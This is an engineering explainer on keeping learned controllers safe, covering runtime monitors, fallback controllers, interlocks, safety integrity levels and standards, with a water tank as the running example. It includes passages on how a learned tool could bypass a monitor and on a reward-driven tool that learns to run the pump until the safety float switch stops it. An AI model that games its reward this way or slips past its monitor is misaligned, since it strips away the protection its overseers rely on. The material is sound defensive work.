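- the monitor knows the state of the process, and its predictions allow for delays and disturbances;
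- the fallback controller works from every state in the safe region;
- every command passes through the monitor, which answers in time.

While these conditions hold, even a poor learned tool cannot push the process past its limits, though it will lose control to the simpler controller more often.

The monitor and the fallback controller also have to keep running when the tool's software crashes. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025) ran a neural network and its safeguards on one chip but in two isolated virtual machines, each with its own operating system. In their first experiment, the monitor also checked that the network's commands were fresh, so either a late command or a dangerous state could trigger a handover.

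### The last safe moment to hand over

Suppose the water tank's pump now takes longer to stop. After an order to stop, it keeps running at full power for 10 seconds, and then its flow falls evenly to zero over the next 60 seconds. The fallback is the one-line controller from the first section. Its setpoint is 5 m, and it orders the pump to stop whenever the level is above 7 m. The drain stays shut.

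The level rises at 0.03 m/s during the delay. It then rises more and more slowly until the pump's flow matches the town's draw of 0.2 m³/s, 36 seconds into the run-down:

rise during the delay = 0.03 × 10 = 0.30 m

rise during the run-down = ½ × 0.03 × 36 = 0.54 m

The water peaks 0.84 m above where it was when the order was given, so the handover must happen by the time the water reaches 9.16 m. At lower flows, it can happen at a higher level. The highest safe level for a handover is 10 − d − 6d², where d is the pump's flow minus the town's draw.

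| Pump flow at handover (m³/s) | Rise after the order (m) | Highest safe level (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 9.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 9.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 9.16 |

A monitor that only compares the latest reading with 9.16 m can hand over control too late to prevent a flood. If the level is 9.15 m with the pump at full power, the monitor keeps the tool in control, and the next reading is 9.45 m. If the monitor hands over then, the rim would have to be at 10.29 m to prevent a flood. With the prediction in step 2, the monitor lets full power continue only if the level is no higher than 8.86 m, because the next reading will then be at most 9.16 m. As with a safety filter, engineers have to lower this threshold further to allow for sensor error.

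If the handover comes at 9.5 m, 3.4 m³ of water spills over the rim. A handover at 7 m is safe but gives up 21.6 m³ of storage compared with a handover at 9.16 m, nearly a quarter of the volume that would otherwise be usable. It also interrupts the filling tool whenever the tool would store cheap water above 7 m, even when nothing is wrong.

### A fielded system without a learned controller

The US Air Force has used the same principle on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned tool. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a standard recovery, in which it rolls upright and then pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The system compares this path with a stored terrain map. If the path would pass too close to the ground, the system takes over, flies the recovery and gives control back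 to the pilot.

The designers made the system switch late. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon turn off a system that kept interrupting them, so the designers ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing a crash. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016.

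Rescues in service are stronger evidence than simulated ones, but this success would be hard to repeat in many plants. Engineers know very well how an F-16 responds to a pull-up, and the ground it must avoid doesn't move. Even so, the system depends on an accurate map and on knowing the aircraft's position.

### Computing the safe region

A single formula can describe the tank's safe region, but most equipment is more complicated. For such equipment, engineers deliberately compute a region smaller than the true safe region, because including even one state from which the fallback controller fails would undo the guarantee.

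One method starts from the region of attraction, the set of states from which the fallback controller brings the process back to its target. Engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that falls while the fallback controller is in control. If the quantity starts below a certain value, it keeps falling and the process returns to the target.

Nesti and colleagues used this method on a pendulum that a neural network balanced upright at the end of a rotating arm. They combined the angles and speeds of the arm and pendulum into an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the computed region. When someone pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, and the fallback controller took over and restored the balance. The paper presents one such recovery in detail, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how reliably.

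Nesti and colleagues also left out the prediction step, so their monitor checked the pendulum's current state instead of its next one. They did this because computing time was short and the computed region was much smaller than the true one. The slowest round trip through the network took 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control cycle. They acknowledge that the guarantee needs the prediction, although the omission never caused a failure in their experiments.

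Reachability analysis calculates every state that the process could reach from a given set of starting states. Suppose the town's draw can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2 m³/s, and engineers want to test all starting levels between 8.5 and 8.7 m with the pump at full power. In the worst case, the level rises 1.36 m, so the top of the range reaches 10.06 m and the range fails. The engineers then split the range in two. The lower half, up to 8.6 m, peaks at 9.96 m and passes. Repeated splitting finds the edge of the safe region at 8.64 m. With several quantities to split, the number of cases grows quickly, and enclosing each set of states in a simpler, larger shape makes the result more cautious than necessary.

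*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. The first step is to find a small region in which the fallback controller always converges on the path. Reachability analysis then identifies further states that lead into this region without breaking the 1 m limit. Repeating the analysis for different path curvatures means that the monitor only has to allow for the bends ahead instead of every possible bend. The analysis took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback controller. At run time, the monitor needed 0.03 milliseconds on average and at most 4.1 milliseconds, in a cycle of 50 milliseconds.

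In 4,000 simulated runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m when its steering was reversed for three seconds. The monitor predicted only one step ahead. That was enough in simulation because the simulation used the same equations as the safety analysis, but it was not nearly enough on the real robot. The table combines the results for three fallback arrangements on three circular tracks, with injected faults.

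| Steps predicted ahead | Largest deviation in each test (m) | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.40 to 11.44 | 48 | 27 |
| 5 | 1.32 to 2.31 | 58 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 1.11 | 129 | 3 |
| 15 | 0.42 to 0.68 | 70 | 0 |

The equations left out wheel slip, limits on acceleration and the delay before the motors respond. Looking 15 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead made up for these omissions by triggering the handover earlier. But Jäger and colleagues found the 15-step figure by trial, so the evidence that the real robot is safe comes from a limited set of tests, not from the proof.

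The researchers also tested adding a second fallback controller, so that one could recover from larger deviations and the other was faster. In simulation, the pair allowed the main controller to stray 0.44 m on average before a handover, compared with 0.41 m for the better single version. But on the real robot, all three violations at 10 steps occurred with the pair. The researchers traced them to direct switches to the faster version during a recovery.

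Finally, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot around an urban test track three times, with the monitor checking 12 steps ahead. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, and the fallback controller intervened for about a second per run, not counting activations at the start and finish. Because the network drove well, these runs provide little evidence of how the arrangement would handle a serious error.

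### Returning control to the learned tool

The fallback controller needs a rule for when to return control. Suppose the learned tool always requests full power and regains control as soon as the level drops below the 8.86 m threshold. Each time the fallback controller stops the pump, the level peaks and falls below the threshold within two minutes, and the tool restarts the pump. If the pump speeds up as slowly as it slows down, this cycle repeats about every three minutes, or nearly 500 times a day.

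Engineers can set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away, a gap known as hysteresis. If the tank's tool regains control only when the level falls to 6 m, the cycle takes about seven minutes and repeats roughly 200 times a day. On the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues took control from the network when the index reached 1 and returned it only when the index fell below 0.1.

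A minimum dwell time gives a firmer limit. If the fallback controller must keep control for at least 30 minutes, the tool can lose control no more than 48 times a day. However, a single bad reading also suspends the tool for half an hour. The dwell time should apply only to the return of control. If it also applied to the handover, the monitor might have to leave the tool in charge while the tank overflowed.

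Rapid switching can do more than wear out the pump. Two controllers that are each stable can make a process unstable when they alternate, because each handover may briefly push the process further from its target. Suppose a handover at worst doubles the distance to the target, and the active controller then shrinks it by 1% per second:

minimum dwell time = ln(2) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 69 seconds

If handovers come any faster, the distance may grow with each one. This calculation requires known limits on both controllers, so it suits two fallback controllers better than an unverified learned tool. Jäger and colleagues avoided the problem between their two fallback versions by allowing switches only to the faster one, which limits the number of switches in each recovery.

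In Nesti and colleagues' second experiment, a neural network drove a small rover along a corridor while a monitor measured distances with a laser scanner. The monitor capped the rover's speed in two outer zones around obstacles and stopped it in the innermost zone. After a stop, an operator had to confirm that the network could resume control. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

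### Monitors that use the learned tool's output

Designers usually don't let the monitor rely on a learned tool's output. If the tank's monitor took the water level from the tool's estimate, one bad estimate could lead the tool to issue a dangerous command and the monitor to approve it. But without the tool's output, the monitor has less information and has to be more cautious.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out when a monitor can use learned output without losing its guarantee. It starts from an earlier design in which a learned system drives a car and a separate, conventional detector checks for obstacles with a laser scanner. Geometry guarantees that this detector finds any obstacle tall enough for its distance. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the car brakes to a stop. But the detector can't see lane markings, so the car also stops for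 harmless obstacles in the next lane.

Whether the monitor may use an output depends on its relationship to the learned obstacle detector:

- An independent output neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. The monitor may use it, and the researchers chose lane detection as their example.
- An upstream output feeds the obstacle detector, as a preprocessed camera image would. A fault in it could disable the learned detector and the monitor together, so the monitor may not use it.
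- A downstream output, such as a planned route, depends on what the detector found. Using it would create a loop that the analysis does not cover, so the researchers excluded it.

Tests of lane detection in a driving simulator used ten runs for each arrangement. When the learned system failed to detect an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car hit it every time without a monitor and never with one. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the car completed its route in one of ten runs with the original monitor and in seven of ten with a monitor that used lane information, with no collisions in either case.

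The original guarantee applies when only obstacle detection fails, and Bansal and colleagues proved that adding lane information to the monitor preserves it. If lane detection fails at the same time, the monitor with lane information is riskier than the original. Suppose a lane-detection fault has a 20% chance of causing dangerous driving and a 50% chance of misleading the monitor, and an unchecked obstacle-detection fault has a 50% chance of causing dangerous driving. If both faults occur, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give a 20% risk of dangerous driving with the original monitor, 40% with lane information and 60% without a monitor.

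Simultaneous failures may also be more common than the word "independent" suggests. In the experiment, one neural network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and laser data. A fault in this shared processing could corrupt both outputs, even though neither fed the other. The experiment did not test this because the researchers assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles.

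The monitor can also send information back to the route planner. In a separate simulation, it reported the missed obstacle to the planner and let it propose a safe alternative before braking. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. The guarantee still holds with this feedback because the monitor checks the new proposal just as it checked the first.

### Checks on a whole mission

A series of individually safe commands can still cause a failure. The tank's tool could keep the level within its limits all night and still leave too little water for morning demand. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor for the same kind of problem in cars. It predicts whether a command will keep the car safe and whether the car can still pass its required checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal within its fuel budget.

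Researchers injected faults, such as instructions that skipped a checkpoint, into a simulated route planner and ran each method 108 times. The success rates have margins of error of about nine percentage points.

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety only | 44% | 0% |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 44% | 41% |
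| Monitor that predicts safety and the mission | 73% | 59% |

The monitor that checked only the current state detected many faults, but too late to increase the number of completed missions. The new monitor had to predict far enough ahead to be effective. When it predicted one or two steps ahead, the system completed just over half of its missions and used the fallback controller about 15 to 17 times per run. With four steps, the system completed 72% and needed about five fallback actions per run. Longer horizons brought almost no further improvement.

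The planner in these tests followed fixed rules. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, Tsai and Hariri used a learned driving policy instead. The policy completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with a monitor for driving safety and 75% with the mission monitor.

False rejections, in which the monitor blocks a good command, were rare at most horizons and peaked at 11% with a six-step horizon. The published rates in that test are all consistent with just six runs per horizon, so they are weak evidence of which horizon is best.

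The new monitor's failures seem to stem from the fallback controller. In all 30 failed missions that the researchers analysed, the fallback controller had taken over but could not prevent the failure, and 24 of them involved a breach of driving safety. It slowed the vehicle and kept it in its lane, which was not always enough in dense traffic. Nobody had verified that it could recover from every state the monitor accepted, so the system makes failure less likely but does not offer the Simplex guarantee.

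### Replacing the learned tool

Developers often retrain learned tools, and repeating the full safety analysis each time would be expensive. Because the Simplex guarantee does not depend on the tool's quality, engineers should in principle be able to install a new version without a new safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines this claim mathematically. The claim holds for the classic arrangement, in which the tool makes one proposal per decision, the monitor sees the full state and a fixed rule decides. It can fail when any of these features changes.

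Suppose a monitor judges each proposal with a statistical test that wrongly passes 5% of dangerous commands. The old tool made one proposal per decision, but its replacement tries again after every rejection. If it makes ten dangerous proposals and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 dangerous proposals, it is about 92%. This can happen without malicious intent, since many planners work by generating several candidates.

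The fix is to compute the full set of acceptable commands from the state of the process before looking at any proposal. For the tank, the set might be every flow up to 0.3 m³/s. The tool can then retry any number of times, because it can cause harm only if the set itself is wrong. Wan and colleagues proved that limiting the probability of such an error is necessary and sufficient to limit the risk of executing an unacceptable command, whatever the tool does.

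Replacing the tool can also make the monitor's estimate of the state unreliable. Engineers may have calibrated that estimate on records made while the old tool was in control, as with the conformal thresholds described earlier. A new tool can take the process into conditions missing from those records, where the stated error rate no longer applies. Estimates based on known limits to sensor noise avoid this problem. The risk of error also accumulates over time. If the true state has a one-in-a-million chance of lying outside the estimate at each of the tank's 8,640 daily decisions, the upper bound on the total risk grows by almost one percentage point a day. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend estimates whose error rate covers the whole period of operation.

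The hardest problem arises when the monitor sees only part of the state. Suppose wear can lengthen the slow pump's run-down from 60 to 90 seconds. The last safe level for a handover at full power then drops from 9.16 to 8.89 m. While the pump runs at full power, a worn one looks exactly like a sound one, since the level sensor shows the same rise. If a command would bring the level to 9 m at full power, the monitor should allow it with a sound pump and refuse it with a worn one. Wan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any monitor can do both:

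chance of wrongly allowing + chance of wrongly refusing + distinguishability ≥ 1

Distinguishability measures how far the monitor's data differ between the two cases, from 0 for identical data to 1 for a perfect distinction. Here it is 0, so a monitor that wrongly allows the command only 1% of the time must wrongly refuse it at least 99% of the time. No algorithm can improve on this without better data. If a brief test of the run-down at a low level raised distinguishability to 0.95, the two error rates could add up to as little as 5%.

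Without such data, the owner has three options. The monitor can accept only commands that are safe with either pump, which means treating every pump as worn and giving up 27 cm of storage. Engineers can rule out a worn pump by testing the run-down regularly and replacing the pump before it slows too much. If no command is safe in both cases, the monitor can hand control to the fallback controller, which must also cope with a worn pump.

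These repairs also require that the tool cannot bypass the monitor. A rule that skips the check when the tool reports high confidence would allow this, since a model can be highly confident about meaningless input. Lane information raises a similar concern in the design by Bansal and colleagues. If a new driving model starts to infer lanes from the obstacles it has detected, its lane and obstacle outputs are no longer independent, and engineers would have to repeat that part of the safety argument before installing the model.

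The theory by Wan and colleagues is a draft without experiments, and it covers only a single monitor that all commands pass through. If the tank's pump and drain had separate monitors, the pump's monitor might allow full power because the drain is open, at the same moment the drain's monitor allows the drain to close.

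## Interlocks and protection systems that do not depend on the learned tool

Safety filters and monitors both need a correct water-level reading, so a sensor that reads 1.5 m low can make both fail. An interlock can protect the tank without using that reading. For example, the owner could install the float switch mentioned in the first section at a height of 9.5 m. When the water lifts the float, the switch cuts the pump's power, whatever the learned tool, the arbiter or the fallback controller has commanded.

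The right height for the switch depends on how quickly the pump stops. At full power, the water takes 17 seconds to rise from 9.5 m to the rim, which is enough time if the pump stops at once. If the pump kept running after its power was cut, as the slow pump in the previous section did, the switch would have to be at 9.16 m or lower. The switch protects only against overflow, so it will not stop a tool from letting the tank run dry.

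### What independence requires

An interlock is useful only if it keeps working when normal control fails. If the two share a part, a failure of that part can disable both.

| Part | On the tank | What can happen if normal control shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Float switch | The level sensor reads low, so neither the controller nor the interlock acts |
| Logic | Relay | A software crash or a bad update stops both |
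| Power supply | Circuit that must stay live for the pump to run | The supply fails, and the interlock goes dead while the pump keeps running |
| Final actuator | Contactor, a heavy switch that cuts the pump's power | The pump's speed drive jams and ignores every order to stop |

The learned tool must also have no way to change the interlock's settings. Someone has to move a float by hand at the tank, but a digital interlock on the plant's network may accept a new threshold from any device with the right password. Engineers can let the tool read the interlock's state while blocking all messages from the tool to the interlock.

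Even separate hardware can have a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot north of London and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The tank had a level gauge for normal control and a separate high-level switch to stop the filling. *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), a report by the British authorities responsible for major industrial hazards, describes how both failed. The gauge had stuck repeatedly in the preceding months, and it stuck again that night. The switch did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. Poor maintenance had left both devices unreliable, although they shared no parts.

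Independence is harder to establish when the protection system also contains learned components. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, lists ways to make two models fail differently, such as using separate teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors. It also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. But a simulation can only cover causes its designers thought of, so pairing a neural network with a float switch is safer than pairing it with a second neural network.

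### Failure on demand and safety integrity levels

A demand is an occasion on which the interlock has to act. The probability that it fails to do so is its probability of failure on demand, or PFD. A float can rust in place without anyone noticing, because the switch does nothing in normal operation. Staff therefore carry out proof tests, in which they lift the float and check that the pump stops. For a simple interlock:

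PFD ≈ rate of hidden failures × time between proof tests ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a failure at a random moment goes undetected for half the test interval on average. If the tank's switch and contactor together develop a hidden failure once in 50 years and staff test them every year, the PFD is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) groups such figures into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Its general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Both use a second measure, dangerous failures per hour, for functions that have to act often. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, give the ranges:

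| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10 to 100 in a billion |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 to 10 in a billion |

The tank's interlock, at exactly 0.01, is at the top of SIL 1. A SIL also sets requirements for how engineers design, check and document the function, because the parts' failure rates do not reveal design mistakes.

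### The effect of a careless tool

The usual estimate of risk multiplies two numbers:

overflows per year = demands per year × PFD

If the float switch fails one time in 100 and the filling tool drives the water up to it once a year, the tank overflows an estimated 0.01 times a year, or once a century. If the tool does so once a month, the estimate rises to 0.12 times a year, or about once in eight years. Overflows become twelve times as frequent even though the switch is just as reliable.

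The multiplication is right if every demand brings its own 1% risk, for example because the float catches on the tank wall one time in a hundred. It overstates the risk if the 0.01 comes from hidden failures, as in the calculation above. In that case, a failed switch stays failed until the next demand floods the site and staff repair it. The overflow rate then cannot exceed the rate of hidden failures, a limit that the chip maker Analog Devices points out. For the tank, that limit is 0.02 a year. If demands come at random, a closer estimate is:

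overflows per year = 0.02 × (1 − (1 − e⁻ᵈ) ÷ d)

Here d is the number of demands per year, and the part in the outer brackets is the share of hidden failures that a demand exposes before the annual test does.

| Demands per year | Overflows per year, each demand has a 1% risk | Overflows per year, hidden failures only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| 365 | 3.65 | 0.020 |

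If all failures are hidden, increasing demands from one to twelve a year makes floods about two and a half times as frequent. A real interlock can fail in both ways, so the owner needs to know how much each contributes to its probability of failure on demand (PFD). Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD is a reasonable approximation for hidden failures as long as proof tests are at least as frequent as demands.

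Both columns assume that demands are independent of the state of the interlock. If demands average one a year and one in ten comes from a frost that freezes both the level sensor and the float, the expected number of overflows is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 a year, about eleven times the figure for independent failures. Frequent use can also wear out the contactor, in which case a failure rate measured on rarely used equipment no longer applies.

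### How a tool can invalidate the rating

A learning program rewarded for storing cheap water may learn to run the pump until the float switch stops it. This usually works, and the owner sees a full tank. But the float switch, which is a safety interlock, is now used every night for normal control, and nothing else will stop the pump if the switch fails.

IEC 61508 classes a safety function as low-demand if it has to act no more than once a year, and as high-demand above that. A third class, continuous mode, covers functions that keep the process safe as part of normal operation. The 1998 edition also classed a function as high-demand if it had more than two demands per proof-test interval. Lundteigen and colleagues call this criterion outdated. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, argues instead that the once-a-year threshold is technically wrong and that test frequency should decide the class.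 The arithmetic for the tank supports Kenexis's position. With monthly proof tests, the PFD falls to about 0.0008, and simple multiplication by twelve demands a year again gives 0.01 overflows a year.

At twelve demands a year, the tank's interlock operates in high-demand mode. Its hidden failure rate is 2.3 per million hours, which still meets SIL 1, but the owner's estimate of one flood a century no longer holds.

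A more reliable interlock can also lose its SIL rating. Suppose the switch and contactor fail only once a century, which gives a PFD of 0.005 and a rating of SIL 2. Measured in failures per hour, as is usual for high-demand functions, the same equipment has a rate of 1.1 per million, which is SIL 1. IEC 61511 also allows the PFD for high-demand functions and, as Lundteigen and colleagues note, gives no guidance on choosing between the two measures. Using the PFD would still not preserve the SIL 2 rating, because the standard accepts a single channel at that level only in low-demand mode. In high-demand mode, it requires the function to keep working after one part fails. If a change in the learned tool's behaviour moved the interlock into high-demand mode, the owner would therefore need a second switch and contactor to keep the rating.

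More frequent testing can compensate only up to a point. Lundteigen and colleagues analysed a drum that collects gas from a process plant before the gas is burned. A valve has to open when the pressure gets too high, and a separate mechanical device backs it up. The researchers kept the tolerable accident frequency at one in 10,000 years and varied the number of demands, using hypothetical but realistic failure rates.

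| Demands per year | Highest permitted PFD | Level required | Proof tests per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | SIL 2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.002 | SIL 2 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.001 | SIL 2 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | SIL 3 | 36 |

If the tolerable frequency were ten times lower, 20 demands a year would require a proof test almost every day. The researchers consider such schedules unrealistic, partly because the tests themselves wear out the equipment. They recommend giving credit for successful responses to real demands, since each one shows that the interlock works. That would reduce the testing needed on the tank, but it wouldn't supply the missing second channel.

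A tool that regularly trips its interlock can therefore invalidate the rating. The owner can check by recording every trip of the float switch and comparing the yearly count with the number assumed in the safety calculation. If the filling tool causes more trips than assumed, its behaviour needs correcting even if the tank has never overflowed.

### What the standards allow

The IEC 61508 entry on AI, which TR 5469 lists as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", covers one technique for dealing with software faults and was written before today's learned tools existed. The standard nevertheless has a reputation for ruling out AI, and *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from Analog Devices, summarises it as not recommending AI above SIL 1. According to TR 5469, the entry is under review. The standard is also being revised, and the IEC (2025) circulated a draft of the third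 edition's part on definitions for a vote.

TR 5469 deals with learned components directly. It offers an example of a classification with two scales. The first concerns the technology:

- Class I technology can meet the existing safety standards.
- Class II technology can't fully meet them, but additional methods can make up the difference.
- Class III technology has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

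Deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III, while the ordinary software libraries that run them can be in Class I. The second scale classifies AI by how it is used. Levels A and B cover AI that performs or supports a safety function, or that engineers use to develop one. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and Level D covers AI separated well enough to have no effect on it.

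The report's example of Level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. On this reading, the tank's filling tool belongs in Level C, even though it shares no parts with the float switch. It would qualify for Level D only if something else, such as a safety filter, reliably stopped its commands from raising the water to the switch. The difference matters because the classification allows a model to keep learning in service only at Level D.

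TR 5469 describes methods but imposes no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1 as a set of requirements to use alongside those standards. Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a design aid. The specification was still in preparation in 2026. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples, and the comment period for its draft closed on 11 April.

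### What authorities require or advise

Nuclear regulators used to avoid the subject of AI but now discuss it. In 2024, the Canadian, British and US regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which offers principles rather than licensing rules. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes further signs of interest, such as a joint project at the Nuclear Energy Agency to try out regulatory approaches. Bye, a researcher at Norway's Halden project, sees little readiness to put AI into the systems that shut a reactor down. The industry has been sceptical even of ordinary digital equipment in those systems and has relied on diverse designs, analogue backups and formal methods.

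Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. It does not set a maximum failure rate or require a separate interlock, so a learned tool could comply with Article 15 and still place far too many demands on the protection system.

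Under the EU AI Act, AI counts as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A learned replacement for the tank's float switch would clearly qualify. The filling tool is a harder case, because the Act as adopted in 2024 also counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. An owner with a working interlock could argue that the filling tool's failure alone endangers nobody. The duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

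The December 2025 guidance by CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary, but it gives plant owners more concrete advice. The agencies recommend that owners:

- keep a way to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control;
- set performance and safety thresholds at which this happens;
- add the AI system's new ways of failing to existing safety procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing it;
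- agree with suppliers on when operators can switch AI features off.

The agencies also advise owners to compare a tool's false alarms with the base rate of real events. For the tank, this comparison showed that only one in 870 fault alarms was real.

As mentioned in the first section, the agencies warn that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The phrase "such as" leaves it unclear how far the advice extends beyond language models. The same guidance lists keeping a controller in a known safe state as a use of small predictive models, so the agencies evidently do not reject every learned component near a safety function. For language models, the advice fits the earlier evidence on invented values.

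### Whether a learned component can carry a safety claim

A safety claim is a statement, backed by evidence, that a component reduces a particular risk by a particular amount. Engineers disagree about whether they can ever make such a claim for a learned component, or must always rely on the conventional systems around it.

The case against begins with the evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a component's PFD is below some value, engineers need about 3 divided by that value in independent tests without a single failure:

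| PFD to be shown | Failure-free tests |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | About 30 |
| Below 0.01 | About 300 |
| Below 0.001 | About 3,000 |
| Below 0.000001 | About 3 million |

The last row corresponds to the order of reliability that Bye gives for nuclear process control, which he contrasts with the 94% correct answers that might satisfy AI developers. The tests must also resemble the demands that will occur in service, and the count starts again whenever developers retrain the model. A float switch has so few ways to fail that decades of records from other tanks are good evidence about this one. A neural network's record at one plant may be weak evidence of how it will perform at the next. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a response to TR 5469, describes how to verify machine-learning components in safety-critical uses as an open question.

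Opponents can add that the learned controller often doesn't need a safety claim of its own. Bye argues that engineers can confine the inputs and outputs of a learned tank-level controller and test it for its intended use. If the controller still fails, a separate, conventional safety system deals with the consequences. The safety claim can then rest on that system, and the controller only has to be good enough that it doesn't trigger the safety system too often.

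Supporters of learned safety functions answer that conventional devices can't reliably detect some hazards. A fixed rule can detect a high water level, but it cannot reliably recognise a person crossing a dark road, and ordinary relays may miss a broken power line on dry ground. A conventional system that can't detect the hazard can't support a safety claim. If a learned detector prevents the accident, people's safety depends on it whether or not anyone makes an explicit claim for it. Making the claim at least obliges the supplier to state a failure rate and produce evidence for it. TR 5469 leaves room for this approach through Class II, and testing can support claims in the lower rows of SIL 1, since 30 or even 300 representative trials are feasible for many detectors.

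Human supervision does not easily resolve the dispute. TR 5469 warns that a person in the loop may not reduce the risk enough and may even add to it. Its example is a driver who, unaware of black ice, takes over because the automated car seems too cautious. Bye asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight.

The opponents have the better case wherever a simple physical measurement reveals the hazard, as it does on the tank. Replacing a float switch with a neural network would give up good evidence for poor evidence and gain nothing. Where no such measurement exists, refusing every learned component would leave people less safe. In those cases, a modest claim seems justified for a model that no longer learns and has been tested on realistic demands. Stronger claims are not feasible for now because they would require the 3 million tests.

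Many plants can avoid the choice by letting a learned detector stop the equipment but never prevent a stop. On the tank, the detector would get its own contactor in series with the float switch's, so that either one could cut the pump's power. If the detector missed a dangerous level, the float switch would still act, and the owner would claim no risk reduction for the detector. But the detector's false alarms would also stop the pump, more than eight times a day at the rate of the fault detector described earlier.

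## Choosing a safe state and getting back from it

A state is safe only against particular hazards, and often only for a limited time. Cutting the pump's power protects the tank from overflowing, but the town keeps drawing 0.2 m³/s, which empties a full tank in 500 seconds and a half-full one in 250. If the drain valve springs fully open when it loses power, a half-full tank empties in 100 seconds.

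Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, reports that Waymo's driverless taxis got stuck in holiday gridlock on 4 July 2026 and some ran out of battery charge. Standing still kept the taxis from hitting anyone, but those that ran out of charge could no longer move.

### Stopping, carrying on or holding

A fail-safe design sends equipment to a harmless state when control fails, ideally without needing power or software. For example, a spring closes a gas burner's fuel valve, and a train's air brakes come on when the brake pipe loses pressure. This suits processes that have a harmless state and can stay in it.

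An aircraft in flight has no safe state in which its controls can shut down, so they have to be fail-operational, meaning they continue to provide reduced service after a failure. This requires spare equipment that the same failure does not disable. Drinking water supply, hospital ventilation and the steering of a moving car also need fail-operational controls.

Some equipment simply holds the last command. That works for slow processes and short interruptions, provided the last command was a reasonable one. For a half-full tank with the drain shut, the time available is:

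seconds until the tank overflows or runs dry = 50 ÷ difference between pump flow and town's draw

| Response to a failure | Pump | Result for a half-full tank |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe against overflow | Off | Dry in 250 seconds |
| Hold the last command | 0.5 m³/s | Overflows in 167 seconds |
| Hold the last command | 0.25 m³/s | Overflows in 1,000 seconds |
| Go to a fixed flow | 0.2 m³/s | Steady until demand changes |
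| Fail-operational | Full power from 4 m up to 8 m, then off until 4 m | Stays between 4 and 8 m |

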